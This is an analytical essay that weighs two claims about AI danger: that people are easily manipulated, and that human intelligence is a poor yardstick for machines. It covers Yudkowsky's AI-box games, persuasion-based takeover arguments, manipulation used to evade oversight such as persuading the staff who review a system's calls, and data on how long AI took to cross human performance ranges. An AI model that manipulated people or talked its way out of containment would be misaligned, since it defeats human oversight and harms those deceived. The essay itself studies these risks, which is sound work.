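# Human Gullibility, Human Intelligence and the Measure of AI Danger

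## What the two claims say and the terms they use

People usually judge how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is by comparing it with humans. They ask whether it can pass a doctor's exams or program as well as a good engineer, and they expect serious danger once it can. Two claims challenge this habit. The gullibility claim is that people are so easy to manipulate that a machine could do great harm without being brilliant, so anyone waiting for a brilliant machine underestimates the danger. The yardstick claim is that human intelligence is a poor measure for machines, either because the human range (the span from the weakest to the strongest human performance) covers only a small part of a much longer scale, or because intelligence is not what makes an AI dangerous.

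Observers may misjudge AI both because they forget how weak people are and because they measure machines against people, although the two claims are often presented as alternatives. Both claims would be false if people were hard to persuade and human ability were a decent standard for judging AI. Only the first would be true if people were easy to manipulate but human-level tests tracked danger well in every other field. Only the second would be true if people were hard to persuade but machines far surpassed them in biology or computer intrusion. Each claim has a weak form that few would dispute and a strong form that many would, and in much of the argument one side defends the weak form while the other attacks the strong one.

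### The gullibility claim

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, stated the claim in June 2019 at a hearing on persuasive technology, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019). People had worried, he argued, about the moment when technology would overwhelm human strengths, and had "missed this earlier point when technology hacks human weaknesses". His model was stage magic, which he learned as a child. A magician can fool an astrophysicist without knowing any astrophysics, because the trick depends only on knowing the audience's weaknesses. Two months earlier, as Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019) reported, he had granted that AI systems might not match people at their best, and added that machine learning had become very good at exploiting their weaknesses. Harris was talking mainly about social media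 and the software that picks the next video, but the argument keeps its shape when the machine can hold a conversation. It has four steps:

1. Outside influence can move people to act against their own interests.
2. Moving them takes less ability than doing science or planning strategy.
3. Observers watch for brilliance and take its absence as a sign of safety.
4. So harm can arrive before observers expect it.

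Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims about people and skills, so experiments can provide direct evidence about them. Step 3 is about the observers, and it could be false even if the first two steps are true, because a regulator could demand tests for manipulation before any AI has genius-level intelligence.

Step 2 is ambiguous because "not brilliant" can mean either mediocre all round or brilliant at only one thing. The magician example fits the first reading, since the performer needs only modest skill. But in his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Harris also compared watching YouTube to playing chess against Garry Kasparov, with the machines too many moves ahead, which suggests overwhelming ability in one narrow field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something similar in an October 2023 post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces.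 He expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion (better than the best human) well before superhuman general intelligence. If mediocre ability is enough, the danger may already be here, but if it requires a machine that out-persuades every human, an observer who tracks persuasion should see it coming.

The ordering of skills is also open to challenge. A commenter under *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that persuading others has long affected human reproductive success, so evolution probably optimised the human mind heavily for persuasion and far less for mathematics. Machines might then beat people at mathematics long before they beat them at persuasion. The commenter partly withdraws the argument after noting that language models already seem fairly persuasive. The argument still exposes an assumption in step 2, that skills that are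 easy for people also come early to machines. It is a weaker objection to the magician's version, because a machine can be less persuasive than the best human persuaders and still persuade many people.

The weak form of the gullibility claim is that a middling system, like a middling swindler, can do serious harm to some people some of the time. The strong form is that a system can gain control by manipulating people. Harris said of hacking human weaknesses that "that's all it takes to gain control", and the LessWrong post argues that slightly superhuman persuasion would let a machine acquire power through human proxies, including the heads of AI companies. The strong form requires more than gullibility. The machine would have to outwit people, meaning that it gets its way against somebody who is trying to prevent it. A person who is on guard, compares notes with colleagues and changes the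 rules after the first trick is a harder target than a person alone with a phone. The post reports this objection from a friend, who held that societies, unlike software, adapt and push back.

### The yardstick claim

The yardstick claim has two incompatible versions, although people who hold either one will say that human intelligence is the wrong measure.

In the short-range version, intelligence is a real scale that covers insects, people and machines, and the differences among people take up very little of it. The village idiot and Einstein are usually pictured side by side. A machine moving up this scale would spend a long time below all humans and a short time within the human range, so reaching average human intelligence would give almost no warning that it would soon surpass everyone.

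Some supporters of the rival version hold that no single scale of intelligence exists. They think a system is good at some tasks and bad at others, and that there is no fact about whether a machine that proves theorems but gets a shopping list wrong ranks above or below a person. Others grant that there is a scale but deny that it measures danger. They think danger depends on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which depends on resources, access and allies as well as intelligence.

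If there is no scale, the human range cannot be a short stretch of it. The argument from power does not strictly contradict the short-range version, but if it is right, a long climb above the human level would matter much less for safety. The practical advice also differs, because someone who thinks power is the issue wants to know what people have connected machines to, rather than how fast machines are climbing, as a believer in the short range does.

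The weak form of this claim is that a machine's score on a test made for people does not measure how dangerous the machine is. The strong form is that we learn nothing useful about danger by comparing machines with people.

The gullibility claim and the yardstick claim also partly conflict. Step 2 ranks skills by how much ability they take, and "brilliant" belongs to the human scale, so anyone who denies that a scale exists has to restate the gullibility claim one skill at a time. If the human range is short, a machine might go quickly from being a competent manipulator to being a better scientist than any human, so harm could still come before brilliance, but perhaps not long before.

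### Intelligence

A broad definition of intelligence suits this dispute, since a narrow one would settle it in advance. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what well-known definitions by psychologists had in common and concluded that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts. By this definition, a woman shows intelligence if she moves to a city where she knows nobody and does not speak the language, and within a few months has found work and a flat and learned the bus routes. A program that plays one game superbly but can do nothing else shows little intelligence.

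Legg and Hutter also gave the definition a mathematical form. Roughly, it combines the rewards an agent would collect in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate into one number. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes this as a continuous measure running from the simplest reactive agents up to a theoretical optimum, but acknowledges that nobody can apply it directly to real systems. It is probably the best candidate for the long scale that the short-range version needs. An IQ score would not work because it gives only a person's standing relative to a larger group, which is why Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure.

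A single number may not mean much, because somebody has to decide how heavily each kind of task counts, a problem Legg and Hutter call fundamental. Psychologists have also long disagreed about whether intelligence is one ability or many. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and called the common factor g, for general intelligence. L. L. Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities. Many psychologists now accept a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it. But g is a pattern in how human scores vary together, and machines' scores may not follow it.

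*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) accepts that no definition is objectively the correct one, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats Legg and Hutter's as one among several. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, other people are part of an agent's environment, so skill at influencing them counts as intelligence. The gullibility claim therefore has to be the narrower claim that manipulating people requires little intelligence, not that manipulation is something separate from intelligence.

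### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), is a useful starting point for the terms that describe influence. One example can illustrate them all. A man wants his sister to lend him a thousand pounds.

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, so it covers nearly everything a man might try when asking his sister for a loan. If he shows her his payslips and a repayment plan, the persuasion is rational, because it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when she examines it. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening her reasoning. For example, he might remind her who looked after their mother and say he must have an answer tonight, though there is no deadline. Deception is the special case in which he deliberately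 gives her a false belief, such as that the money is for rent when he means to bet it. Coercion changes her options rather than her judgement, as when he threatens to send some old photographs to her employer unless she pays. Taken literally, the definition of persuasion includes threats too, but writers on the subject normally keep coercion separate.

Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main theories into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that each has trouble explaining. For example, nagging involves no trick, and a graphic warning about smoking appeals to feeling but hardly seems manipulative. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that the word's meaning also varies across medicine, politics and law,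 and takes deception or trickery to be the common element.

One of these disagreements affects the evidence directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) follows a common usage in which manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. On the strictest reading, a person who sees exactly what is going on is not being manipulated, so the definition settles in advance whether people notice manipulation. But a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and many people give in to a guilt trip that they recognise. Defining manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning leaves open whether the person notices, so researchers can investigate it.

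Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from trying to bypass someone's judgement, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that harms them. If the sister sees through the false deadline and keeps her money, there is only process harm. The gullibility claim is about outcomes, so counting manipulative messages cannot establish it.

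### Ability, propensity, access and safeguards

The remaining term, "dangerous," covers at least four separate things. For an AI system that answers the telephone for a bank, ability is what the system can do when it tries, such as talking a customer into moving her savings to another account. Propensity is how often it does so. Access is what it can reach, here the customers' numbers, their balances and the system that makes transfers. Safeguards are whatever can keep an attempt from causing damage, such as a one-day delay on large transfers or an employee who reviews the calls.

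European regulators make similar distinctions. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary European Union code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists a model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" as separate sources of risk. The affordances include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, which all belong under access. They also include the level of human oversight and how easily an attacker could remove a model's guardrails, which belong under safeguards. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, highlights the code's requirement to look beyond capabilities and gives a model's tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) as its example of a propensity.

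The four can vary independently. A clumsy persuader that tries to mislead people a million times may do far more harm than a superb one that never tries. When a criminal instructs a system to defraud pensioners, the criminal supplies the intention, so the system's own propensity matters less and its readiness to refuse matters more. Without access, a system cannot mislead anyone, whatever its ability and propensity.

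Gullibility is a trait of the people an AI system talks to. It fits within the EU code's list of risk sources, which includes the vulnerability of the environments a model might affect, including social environments. A system needs less ability to harm customers who are easily led. Easily led staff also weaken a safeguard, because the system might persuade the employee who reviews the calls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight.

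The disagreements concern several questions that can be answered separately. Defenders and critics of the gullibility claim disagree about how far a machine can influence people, how much ability that takes, whether it still works on people who are on their guard, and whether those people notice. Those who distrust the human yardstick disagree about whether human abilities span a narrow or a wide range, and on which tasks, and about whether a machine's score against people predicts what it will do outside the test. Where an AI system has already caused harm, another question is whether greater intelligence was responsible, or whether somebody had given an ordinary system too much access and too few safeguards.

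## The case that machines will easily outwit people

There are two arguments that machines will easily outwit people. One is about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The other is about much weaker systems, which might succeed because people are easily led.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended the argument from superintelligence for more than twenty years. In 2002, he wrote on a web page that a machine thinking faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he explained that humans are not secure systems. When a man cannot think of any argument that would change his mind, a better searcher might still find one. Similarly, a programmer who cannot see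 how to break into her own program would be unwise to conclude that nobody can.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave persuasion a similar importance in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six "cognitive superpowers", skills that would give a machine a large strategic advantage if it greatly excelled at them: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Social manipulation matters especially to a machine without a body, because it can recruit people with hands, bank accounts and authority. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom also thought that strength in a few narrow areas could eventually let an agent colonise space. But he was describing a patient agent with no opponents, so this does not show that such an agent would defeat people who fight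 back.

### The chess argument

People who hear that a superintelligence would defeat them usually ask how. Yudkowsky answers with an argument about chess, which he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeat in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

A page of that supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, gives the example of a person playing against Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than he is. He could not predict its moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as Stockfish, but he could easily predict that it would win. Although the moves determine the result, he can predict the result without knowing them because chess allows an enormous number of possible games and the stronger player knows more about where they lead. So when Stockfish makes a move that surprises him, he should lower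 his estimate of his chances, even if he cannot see what the move is for.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a weaker grandmaster. An amateur trying to predict the next move will make the same guess whichever player's turn it is, but his belief that Kasparov is better changes whom he expects to win.

The argument then extends from chess to the wider world. If a superintelligence outmatches people as Stockfish outmatches a club player, we should expect it to achieve its goals, although we cannot say how. Only someone as capable as the machine could tell a sceptic exactly how it would succeed.

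The book illustrates this step with a parable, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*. Two million years ago, gods who have each sponsored a family of species look over the Earth, and the god of the apes announces that it has nearly won. The others point out that its apes have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god cannot see how an ape's metabolism could produce rocket fuel. The gods are right about the ape's body, but their forecasts are wrong. The parable offers only a single case as evidence, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis has disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

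Yudkowsky and Soares do say how a machine might win. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", discusses how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer. Another part of the book tells a detailed story of a disaster, which they offer only as an example. They use the chess argument to explain why their case should hold even if a reader finds a flaw in the story.

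The logic is sound but limited. A commenter under *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a LessWrong thread about the essay, objected that coin tosses have the same feature, since nobody can predict each toss but anyone can predict that a long run will be about half heads. The commenter meant this as a reduction to absurdity. The comparison does more to demystify the argument than to refute it, but it also shows that each such prediction needs its own grounds. We can predict the coin tosses because we know the coins are fair, and Stockfish's wins because we have a long record of its games. There is no record for a superintelligence, so the grounds have to come from some likeness between chess and the world.

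Chess has fixed rules, and a player who is losing to Stockfish cannot change them or bring in a friend. People facing a hostile machine can cut its power, cancel its passwords or pass a law. But the machine can also do things its opponents never considered, and Yudkowsky would expect the cleverer side to gain more from the lack of fixed rules. We cannot learn from chess whether that freedom would help people or the machine more.

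Yudkowsky grants part of this in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Its main character, Mr Humman, places himself in the "top tier" of chess and believes that no one in that tier can simply be better than anyone else. He then loses to a visiting master who is editing an essay between moves. A young woman explains to him that chess ratings work because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. But the master admits that chess is a smaller universe than the Earth, and that Humman must know many things outside chess that the master does not. The chess argument needs a similar ranking of how well people and machines can get their way in the world at large, and chess results cannot supply one. Anybody who denies that intelligence falls on a single scale will reject the argument at this point.

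Both players also see the whole board, whereas a machine talking to a woman over a text link sees only what she types. *The Power of Intelligence*, an investigation of the limits of superintelligence, argues that there are limits to how well anything can predict a human brain, even with unlimited thinking power. The post *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests possible reasons: a brain may be as chaotic as the weather, simulating one may take too much computing, and a conversation may carry too little information in either direction. If so, a machine could not steer her exactly, but it could still manipulate her as swindlers do, without a model of her neurons.

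Both sides in chess start with equal forces, but a large enough handicap can cancel out better play. People start against machines with nearly all the world's money, weapons and legal authority.

Even dominant players make mistakes. DeepMind's program AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, according to the figures in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*. Stockfish also misjudges some positions. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can achieve nothing. A human sees at once that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning until the end is almost in view. Such lapses hardly matter in a long match. But one lapse might end a machine's plot against people, if somebody noticed and switched the machine off. Alternatively, people might have to stop every attempt,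 while the machine needed to succeed only once. Which side can make more mistakes without losing depends on the machine's access and the safeguards around it.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky has also tried to demonstrate the claim himself. One old proposal for making a dangerous AI safe was to keep it in a box, meaning sealed hardware with a single communication channel to its programmers. When people suggested this to Yudkowsky, he would reply that the AI would talk its way out, and they would say that they could always refuse to release it. In 2002 he began offering these people a bet. He would play the AI and they would play the gatekeeper, in a private text chat of at least two hours. If they hadn't let him out by the end, he would pay them ten dollars.

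Nathan Russell took the bet in March 2002 and let Yudkowsky out. David McFadzean played for twenty dollars that July. He had said that he could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to persuade him, but he let Yudkowsky out too. Yudkowsky's mailing-list post *AI-Box Experiments* names both gatekeepers. People then began to offer him much larger stakes, such as $5,000 if he could talk them into releasing him. *Shut up and do the impossible!* records that he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, which left him with three wins and two losses. He stopped there because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

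The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The AI player may not offer real money, and he may not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing a particular phrase, because the gatekeeper has to actually decide to let him out. The AI player may lie and ignore the usual ethics of argument. The gatekeeper may resist in any way he likes, including by flat refusal, but he has to keep talking. He has to decide without consulting anyone else.

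Neither player may reveal anything except the result, and Yudkowsky has never published a transcript of his games. He explained that people who read a winning argument would reassure themselves that it would not have worked on them, which they cannot do if they do not know what happened. The only hint he gave in the 2008 essay was that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

One win is enough to refute the claim that nobody who has firmly decided to refuse can be persuaded. Since the winner was human, a superintelligence could presumably do at least as well.

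It is hard to conclude much more from five games. If the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. But the sample was not random. The early gatekeepers believed that boxing would work, and the later ones were mostly curious and had money to spend. Since the stakes and the type of opponent changed together, the two defeats do not show that higher stakes make people harder to persuade. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

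The secrecy is a worse problem than the numbers. A gatekeeper may have given in to pressure that would also work on a real guard, or he may have accepted an argument that makes sense only in a game, such as that a win for the AI would make the public take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky says he kept to the spirit of the experiment, but outsiders cannot check what that covered. As a partial remedy, the programmer Hal Finney suggested at the time that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how committed he was.

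*Levels of superpersuasion* adds that the gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and were not guarding a superintelligence. It also notes that prisons hold human-level intelligences quite reliably, even though inmates can talk to the guards. The comparison is little evidence about a mind far above the human level, but it shows how much the rules favoured the AI player, who faced one person with sole authority and no colleagues. Yudkowsky listed games against a committee as a possible variant and left them for others to try.

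Other people also played the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and rewrote the rules because he found them lacking. Either side can therefore win, but we can't infer from a handful of self-selected players how often a real guard would let an AI out.

The original question matters less now that AI systems have internet access. Alexander recalls that around 2005 people said nobody would be stupid enough to give an AI that access, and he says the only reasonable reply now is "lol". A system that is already online doesn't need to persuade anyone to let it out. It might still try to persuade someone to approve a payment or ignore a warning, and it may not need to be superintelligent to succeed.

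### Danger before superintelligence

Sam Altman was describing machines of this more modest kind when he forecast, in October 2023, that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. If he is right, a company could own a program that argues better than every salesman and politician but cannot run a laboratory. Altman thought this might lead to some very strange outcomes, but he gave no evidence for the forecast in his post.

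Tristan Harris sets a lower threshold than Altman, whose machine must beat the best human persuaders. For Harris, a machine only has to exploit human weaknesses, and he thinks technology passed that point years ago with social media.

These arguments bear on whether people underestimate AI. Suppose a government plans to act once an AI system can do the work of a leading scientist. If only the argument from superintelligence is correct, the government is watching roughly the right thing, although Yudkowsky would say it is leaving itself far too little time. If Altman or Harris is right, it is watching the wrong thing, and people could lose their savings to persuasive software for years while the official measure showed nothing alarming.

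The case therefore depends partly on how much persuasive skill serious harm requires. *Levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuaders from those below ordinary human ability, through the good car salesman and the charismatic leader, to a leader who can tailor his message to each of a great many people, a hypnotic persuader, and finally a machine that can make anyone do anything. The paper says it would be surprising if anything above the tailored leader were possible. If nothing above that level is possible, the more extreme fears about superintelligence are unfounded, but the early-danger argument is barely affected, because it needs only the lower levels. A car salesman meets a few customers a day, while a program with his skill could hold millions of conversations at once, and that volume could make up for a low rate of success.

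The post also gives reasons to doubt the lower rungs. Much everyday persuasion is an exchange. A salesman can offer a ride in a fast car, but a chatbot by itself has no money or status to give. Further tailoring may add little once a campaign has sorted its audience into a hundred or so types. Famous persuaders also owed much to their circumstances. Rasputin had a hold over the Russian imperial couple because they believed he could heal their son, and others saw what was happening and murdered him.

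Rasputin's end also shows the limit of the early-danger argument. He manipulated two vulnerable people very successfully but did not outwit those around them.

### Three readings of "easily outwit"

The claim that machines will easily outwit people can mean that this is possible in principle, that some future system is likely to do it, or that present systems already do it. Take a bank employee who has to approve every large transfer. On the first reading, some series of messages would get her to approve a fraudulent transfer. On the second, companies will probably build a system that can find those messages. On the third, a chatbot already on sale can find them. Each reading needs much more evidence than the one before it, and people often argue for one reading and then assert a different one.

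Yudkowsky's 2002 page begins with a dialogue in which one speaker says that a superhuman AI "would just convince you to let it out", then a few lines later says only that it "can probably" do so. In his rules for the experiment, the claim is that it "can". By 2008 his standard reply was that a superintelligence "will simply persuade you". The box games support the claim that an AI can persuade some gatekeepers, but they provide little support for the claim that it will persuade whoever is guarding it.

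Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that new technologies would allow whoever had a superintelligence "to, in principle, probably have a decisive advantage" over everyone else. "In principle" is about what could happen and "probably" is about what to expect, so a listener could take him to mean either. Harris makes a different shift, from the well-grounded point that existing software exploits human weaknesses to the claim that this is enough to gain control.

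Sceptics also argue from extreme cases. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He may well be right, but he has picked an extreme result and a tiny message. We can't infer from his confidence whether a month of friendly conversation could lead him into a bad investment.

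### Whether the claim can be refuted

Critics also complain that nothing could count against the claim. Its proponents can answer any proposed defence by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it that no human can foresee, and if an actual system tries to manipulate people and fails, they can say it was not intelligent enough. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a milder form of this complaint. It calls the book's central thesis unproven and says the authors do not, and "perhaps cannot", settle questions such as whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

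One reply is that we should expect the details to be missing. Conitzer argues in *Ant Aligned Humans* that a superintelligence would probably have options that humans could not have dreamed of, and that no human can give an example, since any example would be something a human had thought of. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the lack of examples as proof that no such options exist, but it is not evidence that they do exist or that they would be good enough to win.

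Yudkowsky's chess essay suggests a better reply. The belief that Kasparov is the stronger player predicts that he will usually win, and a string of defeats would refute it. Similarly, a superintelligence that repeatedly tried and failed to get its way would refute the claim about superintelligence. But nobody can run that test today, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive to record the superintelligence's success. So any useful evidence has to come from weaker systems.

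How much we can learn from weaker systems depends on which version of the claim is being tested. Experiments can directly refute the claim about present systems, but they can hardly count against the claim about what is possible in principle, because no number of failed attempts shows that the right words do not exist. That makes the claim about possibility a poor guide to policy. Experiments cannot directly refute the forecast about future systems, but it would lose support if more capable models were no better at manipulation than their predecessors, or if people who were on their guard and could consult colleagues resisted each new model equally well.

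## Whether human abilities span a narrow or a wide range

If machines are going to surpass people, it matters how long they spend at roughly the human level first. If they stayed there for decades, people would have time to study them, pass laws about them and learn from their smaller accidents. The short-range version of the yardstick claim implies that people should not count on having that time, because the human level covers only a small part of the scale.

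### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of this idea in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He argued that people deal socially only with other people, so they imagine a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at the bottom and Einstein at the top. On his own scale, which starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, he placed the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point a little further along, and the scale extends far beyond them.

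Yudkowsky put the village idiot and Einstein so close together because their brains share a design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic advantages Einstein had were "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs from the village idiot's far more than Einstein's does. Yudkowsky also thought that much greater intelligence than Einstein's was possible, because evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over meat, and a brain with trillions of synapses still struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

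The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By Yudkowsky's account, he objected that "Einstein should be way off on the right". This astonished Yudkowsky, who reserved that end for imaginary minds such as a planet-sized computer, though he concedes that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. The two men may have had different measures in mind, since Einstein is close to the village idiot in brain anatomy but far from him in achievement.

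Bostrom used a similar picture in *Superintelligence* to support his expectation that building a machine as clever as the village idiot would take longer than improving it until it surpassed every human. Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might for all we know match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. A government that waited to worry until machines matched an average person would then have one day to act.

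The argument is that human brains are nearly identical, so only a small change in design separates a dull person from a genius. Such a change should take engineers little work, and therefore little time.

### Broken machines

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, disputes the second step in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She asks the reader to imagine a yard of rocket cars that all look the same, though some can go several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A man building his own car from scratch has almost caught up with the slowest of them, and he reasons that since the cars are so alike, his own will soon be as fast as the fastest. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which somebody could mend in an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design work for a fast one. The man's own car contains none of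 that work, so he might need two centuries to make it as fast.

People could differ for the same reason. A person with a severe cognitive impairment may have a nearly complete copy of a very good design with something wrong in it, whereas an equally limited robot has no such design to repair. Grace's extreme example is a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of a dead person years ago, but it did not then quickly surpass those of living people.

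She also has a reason to expect large differences between people. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so every population carries a stock of them. If many of them affect the brain, people will vary in intelligence whether the brain is easy or hard to improve, so we can't use the variation to judge which it is. She allows that the variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing an equally large improvement.

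The argument shows that similar brains don't imply quick engineering, but it doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, similarly concludes that we can infer very little about the pace of AI from human variation alone.

AI Impacts thinks the human range is wide on performance, though. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their bodies are almost the same in design. AI Impacts acknowledges that some of the gap in mental work may come from learning rather than underlying ability. That would matter for the forecast,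 because a machine that can practise a million times a day might very quickly close a gap that comes from practice.

### How long machines took to cross the range

AI Impacts also looked at how long machines actually took to get from beginner level to the top human level at particular tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
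| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional, not superhuman) | about 21 |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 (one trained person) | 3 |

The chess figure is the most carefully derived. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which score players by their results against one another. It starts with a 1957 program that the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800, a beginner's level, although AI Impacts could not find his source. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human had been rated. AI Impacts did not choose 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, as the end point because one match does not settle who is stronger overall.

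*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early Go programs, which had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and that autumn a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. The draughts figure is based on games against people. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. AI Impacts took most of these dates from Wikipedia, found discrepancies, and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

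StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start of the crossing on private conversations with people who write StarCraft-playing programs. It ends the crossing with a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over MaNa, a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Even that result may overstate AlphaStar's skill. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa largely accepted the complaint that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person.

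ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the exception. People and programs get five guesses at what each photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people with no training, and their median error rate was 19 per cent. The figure for trained humans comes from a single annotator, who had studied the categories and got 5.1 per cent wrong. The best program's error rate was 15.3 per cent in 2012 and about 4.5 per cent in 2015. The time machines took to cross the human range may look so short partly because nobody practises labelling photographs from childhood, as chess champions practise chess. If people did, the top human level would probably be higher and machines would have needed longer to reach it.

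Most of these tasks are games, and Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) acknowledges that games may be exceptions. Machines crossed the human range much faster in arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks. But she saw no clear reason for a general AI to cross it faster than the game programs did, since combining many slowly improving skills should give slow improvement overall.

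Grace did find one possible reason to think an AI could cross the human range quickly. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. From the modest correlation between brain size and intelligence, she estimated very roughly that a human brain would gain about 300 points by doubling in size. Going from a beginner to the best human takes 35 to 69 doublings at the programs' rate, but seven at the brain's. An AI that worked more like a brain might therefore cross the range much faster, though Grace leaves open whether any AI will scale that way.

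### The same range in three units

Whether the human range counts as wide depends on the unit used to measure it. For example, by AI Impacts' count, chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and another 11 to reach the highest level yet. They were therefore within the human range for about 82 per cent of those 60 years.

The result is similar in Elo points. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest human rating on record in 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, a difference of 2,082 points. The best program in July 2020 was rated 3558, or 2,758 points above the beginner. The human range is therefore 75 per cent of the distance from the beginner to the best program, though the comparison is rough because programs and people earn their ratings in largely separate pools.

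Elo is a logarithmic scale, however. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points in a match as the weaker one. We can turn this into a plain measure of strength, on which a player with twice the strength scores twice as much:

strength = 10^((rating − 800) / 400)

The beginner then has a strength of 1, Carlsen about 160,000 and the best program about 7.9 million. In this unit the human range is 2 per cent of the scale, so Carlsen is right next to the beginner, much as Einstein is next to the village idiot in Yudkowsky's diagram.

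None of these is the true width of the human range. Years are the right unit for measuring how much warning people had, while the strength measure gives a better idea of how badly the champion would lose. The figure in years also depends on when the counting stops. If we count up to 2020 instead of stopping 11 years after Rybka, the human share falls to 78 per cent, and it keeps falling as long as programs keep improving.

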